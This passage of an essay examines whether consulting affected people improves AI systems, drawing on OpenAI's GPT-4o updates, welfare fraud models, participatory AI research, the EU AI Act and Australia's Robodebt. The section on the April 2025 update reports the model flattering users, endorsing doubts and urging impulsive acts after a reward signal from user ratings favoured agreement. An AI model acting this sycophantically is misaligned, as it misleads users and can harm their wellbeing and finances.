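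People wouldn't keep returning to chatbots in such large numbers if they found them useless. Their repeated use counts against the idea that developers who don't consult the public will miss what people want. But it can't show whether a chatbot the public had helped design would have been better, or how chatbots affect people who don't use them.

OpenAI can also correct mistakes quickly because it runs the product on its own computers. In June 2025 it released a new version of a model called o4-mini, and its automatic monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. The company withdrew the version within a week. Nobody had to describe the fault in advance or complain about it, as long as the company was tracking something that changed when the fault appeared.

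### The update that users liked

An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, showed the limits of such measures in April 2025, when it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

In one stage of training, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes rate replies higher when the replies agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

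OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good before release. The company then ran A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' reactions. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and on Monday they began restoring the old version.

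This gives some support to the view that experts can be trusted. The testers had noticed a problem, and OpenAI's mistake was giving users' ratings more weight than the testers' concerns. The mistake took only days to undo. OpenAI had also foreseen the risk of sycophancy, having discussed it before and discouraged it in its Model Spec. But OpenAI had applied nearly every safeguard that this view recommends and still didn't catch the problem before release. It said only afterwards that such behaviour could raise concerns about people's mental health.

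The ratings measured how users felt about an answer before they knew its consequences. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. It calls the plan brave, and he gives it a thumbs-up. If the restaurant closes eight months later, he is unlikely to change his rating, and his wife, who lost the same savings, never had a chance to rate the answer. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Talking to users a few weeks into a trial might have revealed what the ratings missed. OpenAI later said that it would give its testers' judgement more weight and would sometimes let volunteers comment on a model before launch, a modest form of consultation.

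### The model that users wanted back

Four months later, OpenAI misjudged its users in a different way. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) recounts how the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice. OpenAI wanted to spare people a confusing menu of models, but many users were upset. Some had relied on GPT-4o for creative writing, others had built their work routines around several of the old models, and a few described losing a friend or a partner. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some cancelled their subscriptions in protest.

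The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it. No consultation could have reversed the decision much faster. But the protest came only after people had lost something they depended on, and a short survey of subscribers would probably have warned OpenAI. The company knew about users' attachment to its models but did not foresee what would happen if it took this one away. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been tracking the attachment for about a year, according to Daring Fireball, but Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told reporters that the level of it surprised him, as TechBriefly relates.

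Bringing GPT-4o back may not have been good for the people who asked for it. Willison quotes an OpenAI post from the week before the launch, in which the company acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Users' protests restored a model with a known weakness that may have mattered most for some of the people who missed it. Norman's advice to listen to customers without always obeying them seems sensible here, although someone who has lost their main source of company might reasonably doubt that OpenAI knows enough about their life to decide for them.

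The protesters' influence also depended on how many they were and whether they paid. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice that it would permanently remove GPT-4o. It said that the earlier feedback had shaped its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage is of all users, although OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI removed the model as planned on 13 February.

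### People who cannot leave

Unlike ChatGPT's users, who could at least cancel their subscriptions, a welfare claimant can avoid the fraud-detection model only by giving up her benefits. The company that built it wouldn't lose a customer if she did, because its customer is the welfare office.

| Person | Can they leave? | How the developer might hear from them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT subscriber | Yes, by cancelling | Ratings, usage data, lost income |
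| Wife of a ChatGPT user | No, she has no account to close | Only if she complains |
| Caseworker using the fraud model | Only by changing jobs | Feedback passed on by the office |
| Claimant scored by the fraud model | Only by giving up benefits | An appeal to the office, if it passes the problem on |

User feedback can even lead a developer to make a system more harmful to its decision subjects. Suppose the developer of the fraud model tests two screens. One shows caseworkers the records behind each flag, which take half an hour to read. The other shows a score and a one-line reason, which take five minutes. In a month, caseworkers review 200 flags on each screen, 150 of them wrongful. With the detailed screen, they recognise 140 of the innocent people and freeze payments to the other 10. With the quick screen, they recognise 100 and freeze payments to 50. The caseworkers have long queues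 and prefer the quick screen, so the developer adopts it. For every 200 flags, 40 more innocent families then go without money than would have with the detailed screen.

Testing can do better than ratings here if someone measures what happens to the people the decisions are about. The Swedish researchers counted false alarms and missed cancers, so their evaluation of Transpara reflected outcomes even for women who had never heard of it. A welfare office could ask a second caseworker to recheck a random sample of flags, and record how long each wrongly flagged family waited for its money. Those are fairly obvious things to count, but the office is less likely to count the people who stop taking extra shifts for fear of being flagged, unless a claimant tells it that this is happening.

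## Why consultation may change little without power to decide

Suppose the welfare office invites 30 claimants to discuss its fraud model before launch. They warn that the model will wrongly flag people who work irregular shifts, and they ask the office to keep paying people while it investigates them. The office publishes a summary of the meeting but launches the model unchanged, because it has already budgeted for the expected savings. More information wouldn't have helped, since the office already knew about the problem. In Amsterdam, a council representing welfare claimants advised against the city's fraud model, and the city piloted it anyway.

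Critics of consultation accept that affected people know useful things, but think organisations usually ask about decisions they have already made, or ignore the answers they don't like. So they think *a*, the chance in the earlier formula that the team acts on what it hears, is very low. Some also think consultation can be worse than nothing, because it takes people's time and makes a bad decision look fair.

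### Participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned AI researchers about participation-washing because they had seen it in other fields. For example, some cities require a workshop with residents before they approve a building project, but the experts may then ignore what residents ask for. Such a rule gives the builder a reason to hold a workshop but no reason to change the plans. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) gives an older example from the 1920s, when British administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs, which made colonial rule look more legitimate than it was.

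Participation-washing, in which an office consults claimants without meaning to listen, looks much like honest consultation in which the office rejects their advice for good reasons. Dates can help distinguish the two, because claimants could hardly have changed the model if the office signed a contract for the finished version before the meeting. It also helps if the office publishes its reasons for rejecting each suggestion, since outsiders can then judge them.

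### Work that people do for nothing

Sloane and colleagues also point out that much participation in AI is unpaid work. People label images when they pick out pictures in a reCAPTCHA, the test websites use to keep out bots. Drivers who use Google Maps supply the data for its traffic predictions. Many people do this work without realising it. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out, and offer to pay those who agree.

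The drivers at least get traffic predictions in return. A claimant who pays a babysitter so she can spend an evening telling officials about her worst month gets nothing back if they launch the model unchanged. Paying 30 claimants €20 an hour for three hours each would cost the office €1,800. They would no longer be working for free, but they would have no more say than before.

People who run their own projects can also lose out. More than 400 people from over 20 countries organised online to improve machine translation for African languages, and produced tests of translation from English into 39 of them. Birhane and colleagues worry that companies could use the freely shared data and tools to build profitable products that do little for speakers of these languages.

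### The demand for a right to refuse

In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. To keep control of the recordings, they refused to share them with outside companies and insisted that Māori must build any technology that uses them and benefit most from it. Birhane and colleagues regard refusal as a form of participation. They suggest that anyone planning a participatory project should ask whether participants can question the product's existence, and whether they can withdraw without harm to themselves or their communities.

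Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue in *Beyond Participatory AI* that real control includes being able to refuse to let anyone develop the system at all, and that participation needs legal backing, or "participation teeth". They would involve representative groups, since not everybody can take part.

How a right to refuse would work depends on the system. If each claimant could opt out of the fraud model, people committing fraud would be among the first to do so, and caseworkers might start to treat opting out as suspicious. A right to refuse this model would therefore have to be collective, so that claimants' representatives could stop the office from using it on anyone. Māori speakers could refuse without anyone's permission because they held the recordings that companies wanted. The welfare office holds its claimants' records, so claimants can refuse only if a law or agreement gives them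 that power.

### One model for countless settings

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, make participation harder. A company trains a model on a vast amount of data, and other organisations then adapt it for use in places such as hospitals, schools and banks. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024) that these models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape a model meant to work almost everywhere.

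They blame this partly on corporate control. The companies answer to shareholders and often aren't liable for what others do with their products. Partnering with an advocacy group would also expose the companies to public criticism. When a company pays people to compare pairs of answers, or asks outside experts to look for faults, it still decides what to do with the results.

The other cause would remain even if a charity or a government owned the model. People know most about their own circumstances, but the developer of a general-purpose model wants rules that hold everywhere. Suresh and colleagues give the example of a high-school teacher, who can only offer an opinion on whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. If the developer asks her about a tutoring tool for her own classroom, she may know which pupils would use it to avoid learning.

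Recruiting a representative sample doesn't solve this problem. If one adult in 500 receives a particular disability benefit, a representative sample of 1,000 adults will include about two recipients, so a fault that matters only to them will get about two votes. The developer could recruit 200 recipients instead, but it would have to do the same for every other group the model might affect, and it doesn't know all of the model's uses in advance.

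Suresh and colleagues therefore want most participation to happen closer to particular uses. In one of their hypothetical cases, patient organisations pool recordings of different accents and dialects, which a single clinic would struggle to collect. They use the recordings to adapt a shared model that transcribes medical appointments, and to check it for errors. Each hospital then decides with its patients and staff whether to use the tool. This would give people a specific tool to discuss and the option of rejecting it. But the adapted model would inherit faults from the general model it is built on, which the patients don't control. Suresh and colleagues suggest people can sometimes gain influence over general models by acting together, as when news organisations and their writers jointly demand payment for the articles that companies use in training.

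### What 80 research projects let people decide

In the best-known measurement of how much say participants get, Delgado and colleagues searched computing and AI conference papers for projects that had used participatory methods to design an AI system, and found 80. Two of them coded each paper for why people took part, who they were, what they could influence and how.

| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
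|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Help shape the model, such as its features, its objective or its decision threshold | 8 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI as the solution | 0 |

In 74 projects, the leaders chose the participants themselves. Only 18 papers described going back to the same people more than once. If these projects had been building the fraud model, most participants could have commented on the screen that shows a flag, but few could have discussed how many innocent people the model should flag.

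The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because Delgado and colleagues included only papers about designing an AI system and so would probably have missed any project that participants stopped at the start. Most of the papers also come from research, so they are limited evidence of how companies or governments behave. More importantly, the review measured what participants were allowed to influence, while the critics' prediction about *a* is about how often teams act on what they hear. A team might let people comment only on the interface and then adopt every suggestion.

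The researchers also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reply that it sometimes isn't, because token participation can exploit people or take the place of something better. Some teams asked policymakers to summarise users' views, or consulted colleagues who had grown up in similar circumstances, instead of asking the affected people themselves. Others trained a model on participants' preferences and let it vote for them. In one such project, many people's priorities had changed by the time the team finished asking about them, so a model trained on their first answers would have voted against their later views.

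### Why companies consult people

Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who work on AI, and interviewed 10 of them, to estimate how far current practice in commercial development could deliver the five benefits they had found in guidance documents. None of those documents came from private companies.

| Promised benefit | Organisations promising it, out of 29 | Estimated contribution of current practice |
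|---|---|---|
| Moving some decision-making power to affected people | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the system's surroundings | 26 | Medium, for a limited range of people |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Medium, for a limited range of people |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low, for a limited range of people |

Most survey questions were about one system the respondent had worked on, which made it harder to answer with good intentions rather than actual practice. The most common reasons for involving people were to understand their needs (58%) or concerns (52%), to make the system easier to use (48%), and to meet customers' expectations (41%). In all, 28% wanted to meet legal requirements, and they tended to rank this reason highly. Only 14% wanted to increase public trust, and 11% wanted to give some control to the people the system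 affected.

Companies mostly involved people who might use the product or help to sell it. Typical users had been involved by 58% of respondents. Only 11% had involved affected people who weren't users, although 32% said their system affected such people. Similarly, 4% had involved the general public, while 28% said their system affected it. Respondents who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve it. However, only about five of the 130 respondents had involved the general public, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

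The interviews suggest why companies might not act on what they hear. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what people told them could conflict with the company's commercial interests, and seven mentioned conflicts with what managers or colleagues already believed. None had worked out a system's purpose with its users or other affected people. One had warned managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that the managers cared only about the company's reputation.

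The survey by Kallina and colleagues is fairly good evidence that companies involve people for commercial reasons, but weaker evidence that the involvement achieves little. The researchers based their estimates on motives and methods and didn't check whether the systems improved. A company that tests a form only to increase sales may still fix a confusing question. Most of the respondents came from a paid survey site, and many were men in the UK. They may also have been unusually interested in the subject, in which case other companies probably involve people even less.

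### Projects that share more power

Mushkani's mapping of 131 projects, by contrast, seems to show that sharing power is common. Communities led 39 projects, another 26 used co-design, and 22 gave people a part in governing the system. Only 6 were public consultations. But Mushkani worked from public documents and left out user testing that gave people no influence over decisions, so the collection was bound to favour projects that share power. A document that describes an oversight board also doesn't prove that the board changed anything, and Mushkani gave 25 records the lowest of three evidence grades. The search was mainly in English and German, so the collection probably misses many projects elsewhere.

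The people affected may also lose their influence when the system launches. *To be truly participative*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, draws on fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines. It warns that even highly participatory projects often hand control back to the builders at launch, although the builders keep retraining the system and putting it to new uses. For example, claimants who agreed to a fraud model for one benefit might find two years later that the benefits office was using it for five.

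### What EU law requires

The same essay says that the EU's AI Act requires stakeholder involvement, but the Act mostly encourages it. Under Article 27, public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers must assess a high-risk AI system's possible effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, and how people can complain, and then notify the authorities. A welfare office's fraud model would probably count as high-risk, but the office could complete the assessment without speaking to a claimant.

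Recital 96, in the Act's non-binding introduction, says that organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders" in the assessment, including representatives of affected groups. According to Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, the European Commission's original proposal contained no such assessment. The European Parliament added it, and member states contested it. Critics have faulted the final version for not requiring meaningful engagement.

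Workers get slightly more. Under Article 26, employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers, but employers don't have to ask for their views. Recital 92 makes clear that older duties to inform and consult workers still apply. The Act also promotes participation in design through codes of conduct for developers, but these are voluntary.

The duties in Articles 26 and 27 have not yet taken effect. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, deployers' duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as welfare and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The rights assessment in Article 27 covers only the listed uses, so it begins on the earlier date. EU data protection law already requires an organisation that must assess a risky use of personal data to seek the views of the people concerned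 or their representatives, but only "where appropriate", which leaves it a good deal of discretion. None of these provisions gives affected people a veto.

### What consultation can fix and what a veto can block

Consultation can still fix faults that the office would want to fix once it knew about them. If claimants report that letters arrive after the deadline, the office can send them earlier at little cost and has no reason to refuse. It has much more reason to refuse a request to keep paying people under investigation, since that would cost money. The power to decide therefore matters most when the interests of the office and the claimants conflict, and critics can fairly reply that some of the worst harms involve such conflicts.

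But people can use a veto to benefit themselves and harm others. If radiologists had held a veto over the AI in the Swedish screening trial, those who feared for their jobs could have blocked it, harming women whose cancers it helped to find. The poorest claimants might also have no say in how a veto is used. Birhane and colleagues note that the people who miss out on participation are typically the worst-off, including those who can't read well, have no time or don't know the right people.

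A veto can also block good systems by mistake. In an invented example, a city proposes ten AI systems, of which six would each bring €2 million in benefits and four would each do €3 million of damage. If claimants' representatives veto three of the harmful systems, they prevent €9 million of damage. If they also wrongly veto four good ones, the city loses €8 million in benefits but is still €1 million better off than it would be without the veto. A fifth mistake would leave it €1 million worse off. A veto can therefore be worth having even if its holders make many mistakes, provided they stop enough harm.

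Sharing power also takes money and time. *To be truly participative* reports that in Malawi the cost of travel, translation and payments for community meetings exceeded typical budgets for developing AI. It also acknowledges that communities may decide too slowly in an emergency.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against Democratizing AI*, objects that the case for broader participation in AI decisions is weak, and that such participation uses a lot of resources and overlaps with existing forms of governance. An elected city council, for example, can already reject a fraud model. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can't opt out of AI now that medicine, finance and the courts depend on it, so they should have a say in it. Their argument is a good reason for democratic control of a welfare model, but it doesn't show that a claimants' panel should have that control instead of the council. Birhane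 and colleagues themselves say that participation organised by companies can't replace democratic politics.

On the other hand, claimants are a small share of voters, and a council may never hear their objections. A city could let a claimants' panel delay the launch until the council had debated the panel's objections and voted in public. This would stop the office from quietly ignoring the objections without letting the panel permanently block a useful system.

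## Whether developers can predict what affected people would tell them

Claimants' advice is worth paying for only if the welfare office couldn't have worked it out itself. Officials can imagine being a claimant, test the model on old cases, or ask a language model what might go wrong. If these methods produce what claimants would have said, *q* in the earlier formula (the chance that asking claimants reveals a serious fault the team would otherwise miss) is close to zero. Researchers have tested fairly carefully whether outsiders can guess what claimants want, but the evidence on whether outsiders can guess what will go wrong for claimants is much weaker.

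### Guessing what claimants want

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the US and UK to choose between having public servants decide benefit applications and having an AI program decide them sooner but wrongly reject more people who were entitled to help. About half the participants answered for themselves. The rest tried to answer as the other group would, claimants as non-claimants and vice versa.

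The US survey had 987 participants, about 20% of them claimants. Participants read that public servants took eight weeks to decide. They considered 36 versions of the AI program, which were one to six weeks faster and made 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. They rated their preference for each version from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, participants would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide in all 36 versions.

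The UK survey had 1,462 participants, nearly half of whom received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. People may not try very hard to guess well if they gain nothing from it, so this time the researchers paid for accuracy. Participants earned 3p for each guess within five points of the other group's average, so they could add up to 60p to their £1.60 fee over 20 guesses.

| Average over all versions, on the 100-point scale | US survey | UK survey |
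|---|---|---|
| How much less willing claimants were than non-claimants | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 too high | 4.2 too high |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 too low | 0.9 too low, which could be chance |

Non-claimants who simply gave their own opinions would have been wrong by 5.9 points in the US and 5.7 in the UK. Those who tried to think like claimants were wrong by 6.4 and 4.2. Imagining life as a claimant therefore didn't reduce the error in the US, and reduced it by only about a quarter in the UK. The payments may explain the UK improvement, but the UK survey also concerned a different benefit and a different range of delays.

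The researchers also found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had received other benefits, knew a claimant, or expected to claim soon. The UK survey may have been too small to detect a modest advantage. Still, the result is a reason for caution when teams consult colleagues from similar backgrounds instead of the affected people, as some in Delgado and colleagues' review did.

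Claimants in the UK guessed non-claimants' preferences well, which fits standpoint theory's argument that people with less power have to learn how people with more power think. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders*, the preprint of this research, covered only these two surveys and concluded that claimants could estimate non-claimants' preferences without bias. The published version adds a third study that makes this conclusion less clear.

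In that study, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between two AI programs 30 times. Halving the wait made claimants 11 percentage points more likely to choose a program, and non-claimants 19 points more likely. Raising the chance of a wrongful rejection from 30% to 45% made claimants 58 points less likely to choose it, and non-claimants 64 points less likely. Non-claimants overestimated how much both speed and accuracy mattered to claimants. Claimants misjudged non-claimants too. They underestimated by 8.0 points how much accuracy mattered to non-claimants.

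Claimants gave less weight than non-claimants to both features, which is odd because the programs didn't differ in any other way. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants don't recognise. Claimants may also have chosen less consistently, which would make both features look less important. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because participants could only choose a program, not say what was missing from the description.

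### How much a few points matter

An error of 4.2 points out of 100 is small, and answers varied far more within each group than between the groups. When the UK survey described an AI that was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, the average answer was 45.4, with a standard deviation of 28.7. If claimants vary that much among themselves, the average answer of five randomly chosen claimants would typically be about 13 points away from the average of all claimants. Reducing that error to 4.2 points would take about 47 claimants. A small workshop could therefore give a worse estimate of what claimants want than a few hundred non-claimants guessing.

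A survey of claimants would avoid both problems. Paying 350 claimants £1.60 each would cost £560, plus the time to write the survey and find the people. At that price, a survey can be worth doing even if the office's own guess would have been nearly right. Dong and colleagues recommend involving potential claimants in co-design, or finding technical ways to build in their preferences. They didn't test whether co-design would produce a better system, but their results are a good argument for surveying claimants.

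A survey can also test an assumption that seems too obvious to question. In the UK survey, the researchers told some participants that rejected claimants could appeal to public servants. Those participants believed it but were not significantly more willing to let a faster but less accurate AI decide. Officials might have expected claimants to accept such an AI as long as a person heard appeals.

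The choices were hypothetical. The participants all came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so the study probably missed claimants who struggle with online forms. Those claimants might well be more wary of AI than the ones who took part.

More importantly for the fraud model, the people guessing were ordinary members of the public. Caseworkers who talk to claimants every day might guess better, but developers who have never met a claimant might not, and they might also give too much weight to the features that are easiest to measure. The team is now studying vulnerable groups' views of a wider range of government decisions in Denmark, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025).

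Even a perfect guess about preferences would leave most of the office's problem unsolved. An official could correctly predict that claimants would give the AI program 40 out of 100 and still not know that the form has a confusing question or that the office's letters arrive after the deadline. These experiments tested only predictions of what people want, not knowledge of what is wrong with a system.

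### Faults that users found after the experts had looked

In an audit, experts test a system for bias and other harmful behaviour. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which people came across such behaviour while using a system for ordinary purposes. In one, a man posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and Twitter's software automatically cropped it to show only him. Other users posted their own pictures, compared results, and found more cases in which the software kept white faces and cropped out Black ones. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

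Experts can miss a fault because they lack the knowledge that makes it obvious. Google Translate turned a Persian message of condolence into English congratulations when it was addressed to people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. A tester who doesn't know Persian would see a good English sentence and miss the mistake, which anyone who reads both languages would notice at once.

Experts can also check thoroughly for some kinds of bias and miss others they hadn't thought of. One team spent many months finding and reducing gender and racial bias in software that writes captions for images. After the release, the team learned that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches.

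Some of the people who found these faults were experts. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, searched for her own name and saw an advertisement linking it with an arrest record. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, was working with facial-analysis software that failed to detect her face. Each noticed the fault because it affected her, and her training helped her show through formal research that it was part of a pattern. An expert team that included people like them might have found both faults earlier, which is an argument for hiring affected people as well as consulting them.

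However, we can't estimate from these cases how often experts miss serious faults. Shen and colleagues began with well-known cases they had already heard of, then searched news sites and social media for more, so they started from user audits that had succeeded or at least attracted attention. They describe the work as exploratory and don't claim the collection is complete.

Suppose that a system has 100 faults. Expert testers find 90 before release, users find 8 afterwards, and nobody finds the other 2. A researcher who collects users' discoveries will have 8 faults, all of which the experts missed. The experts will look useless, although they found 90% of the faults. The collection will also leave out users who suspected a fault, tested for it and were wrong. To estimate *q*, a researcher would need to follow a set of systems from before their release and record who found each fault, including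 the unremarkable ones.

The argument for early participation is also weaker because people may notice some problems only when they use the finished product. Twitter's users found the cropping problem this way, and factory staff learned that the camera couldn't read yellow circuit boards once it was running. Twitter's users might not have thought of the cropping problem in a workshop a year earlier. These cases could reasonably count as evidence that user feedback works, but the feedback came after people had already been harmed. A wrongly frozen benefit harms a family much more than a badly cropped photo does.

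Twitter's users also had the advantage of being able to upload picture after picture, changing one thing at a time to see what the software did. A welfare claimant can't submit 50 applications with slightly different earnings to find out which ones the fraud model flags. She sees only the decision on her own case and may never learn that a model was involved. The welfare office could let a claimants' organisation run similar tests before launch, using invented applicants. Shen and colleagues think user audits probably work best when people with varied experiences investigate together, which is another reason to involve an organisation.

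### Tools that list possible harms

Software may help if the difficulty is thinking of everything that might go wrong. In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) built a tool that works from a short description of a planned AI system. GPT-3, an early large language model, suggests who might be affected. The tool then produces an unfinished story for each combination of a kind of person and a kind of error. In one about hiring, the reader is a job applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified, and has to say what harm might follow. Each story gets three endings from online workers and three from GPT-3.

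The researchers tried this on five imaginary systems and collected 4,113 answers, only 7% of which were nonsense or described no harm. They then counted how many kinds of harm came up for the average affected person or group.

| Imaginary system | Online workers | GPT-3 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring employees' messages | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Moderating social media posts | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
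| Diagnosing disease | 8.2 | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Approving loans | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

GPT-3 did about as well as the online workers on this count, and the two together did better than either alone. Part of that improvement is probably because the last column draws on twice as many answers as the others. Six answers from GPT-3 alone might also have covered more kinds of harm than three. But the workers and GPT-3 also tended to give different answers. The workers more often mentioned legal trouble and damaged reputations, while GPT-3 more often mentioned lost opportunities and poor service.

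This comparison is mainly between online workers imagining a harm and a language model doing the same, so the workers shouldn't be treated as the affected people. All 98 were from North America, and of those who answered a question about whether an AI system had ever harmed them, only 15% said yes. Many had presumably applied for a job or a loan at some point, so they weren't complete outsiders.

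Buçinca and colleagues also showed the results to nine specialists in responsible AI, who found some harms they thought they would have missed. The specialists warned that the tool could replace the work of thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. The study collected an average of about 820 answers for each of the five systems. A welfare office with a list that long would have to decide which harms were likely and which were serious, and claimants could help it decide.

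Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, used a similar method to link kinds of bias with kinds of harm in medical diagnosis and hiring. They recruited 251 students, mostly in science or technology, gave them an hour's lecture on AI bias, and asked them to answer as patients, job applicants, developers or organisations. ChatGPT answered the same questions. The students picked harms from a fixed list, so they couldn't report one the researchers hadn't thought of. A few students chose violence for stories that contained none. The researchers combined the students' answers with ChatGPT's without comparing the two. They acknowledge that the students' experience can't replace that of people who actually hold these roles.

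Developers can also look up what has already gone wrong elsewhere. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes an earlier tool, Farsight, which finds reports of past incidents similar to what a developer is building and suggests who else might be harmed. The paper's own tool searches 2,034 incidents involving AI, algorithms and automation. It compares each with the new product on features such as the technology, the setting and the intended users, then shows the developer the closest matches. For a digital wallet, it suggested an incident that a search for digital wallet failures would have missed, in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations.

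GPT-4o, a later model, picked this tool's suggestions over those of a simpler text search in 212 of 246 comparisons. This may overstate the tool's advantage, because the researchers had trained it on relevance ratings produced by GPT-4o. The researchers' own choices matched GPT-4o's in 86% of a sample of 50 comparisons. Separately, 21 students and researchers who knew AI well rated their plans for assessing risks more highly after using the tool. There was no control group, so they might have improved their plans just by spending another hour on them.

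The original version of the tool, which was meant to help anticipate harm, compared incidents with products on eight features. None of them recorded which vulnerable groups an incident had affected. Tang and colleagues noticed this gap only when they asked the 21 people using the tool, and they then added a feature for affected groups and 12 others.

A search of past incidents also depends on somebody having reported them. If claimants in another city complained about a fraud model and a journalist wrote about it, a developer who never meets a claimant may learn about the problem through the tool. That spares people from explaining the same problem to every new team. But if those claimants blamed themselves and kept quiet, there is no report for the tool to find.

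The AHA!, ECHO and RiskLens papers did not compare their tools with people whom a real system had harmed. Their results show that such tools can help developers think of more harms, but not that the tools find what affected people would have found. A fair test would give one team a tool and another team the same budget to talk to affected people, before either had seen the system in use. Researchers could then check which team had predicted more of the faults that later appeared.

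### Language models that play the participant

A developer could go further and ask a language model to play the affected person. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) includes the instructions for a tool that adds GPT-4.1 to a brainstorming session. The instructions give the model the role of a participant who is an expert in recent AI developments, and limit its answer to one specific risk in fewer than ten words. This may help a quiet group start talking, but the model is playing another expert. To play a claimant, it would need the information that a claimant has.

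Some evidence suggests that language models can imitate people's choices. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Horton, who used them to repeat past experiments in behavioural economics and described them as imperfect models of humans. The welfare surveys could be used to test whether models can also predict preferences. A researcher could ask a model to predict the average claimant's answer to each of the 20 UK questions, then compare its error with the non-claimants' error of 4.2 points. The test would take little work because Dong and colleagues have published their data, although a model trained on their paper would have an unfair advantage. If a model passed, an office could skip some surveys, at least on questions much like those that researchers have already put to real claimants.

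Finding faults is harder to simulate, because some of the relevant facts are local and nobody has written them down. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-3, and a good one could easily list possible faults, such as late letters or a form that confuses people with several jobs. It could probably produce 50 in a minute. But it would have no data showing that in this city the letters go out on Fridays and reach one housing estate the following Thursday, two days after the deadline, unless someone had recorded it. The office could use the model's list to decide what to check, and then ask residents.

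## Whether well-known AI failures came from leaving people out

People who argue for participation often point to well-known cases in which a government or company launched a system with a fault that looks obvious in hindsight, and thousands of people suffered. Such a case supports the claim about unanticipated failures only if outsiders could have spotted the fault and would have raised it if asked, the developers would have acted on it, and ordinary testing or legal review would have missed it. Five often-cited cases differ a good deal on these points.

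### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was the Australian government's scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. A computer applied a simple rule to a very large number of people, and the scheme used no machine learning.

Australians on benefits reported their earnings each fortnight, and their payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided the tax office's figure for a person's annual earnings equally among 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they hadn't hidden any earnings, then demanded money from those who couldn't.

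Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She truthfully reports earning nothing while she claims. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system treats her as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight of her claim. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the department concludes it overpaid her by A$425 a fortnight and asks for A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

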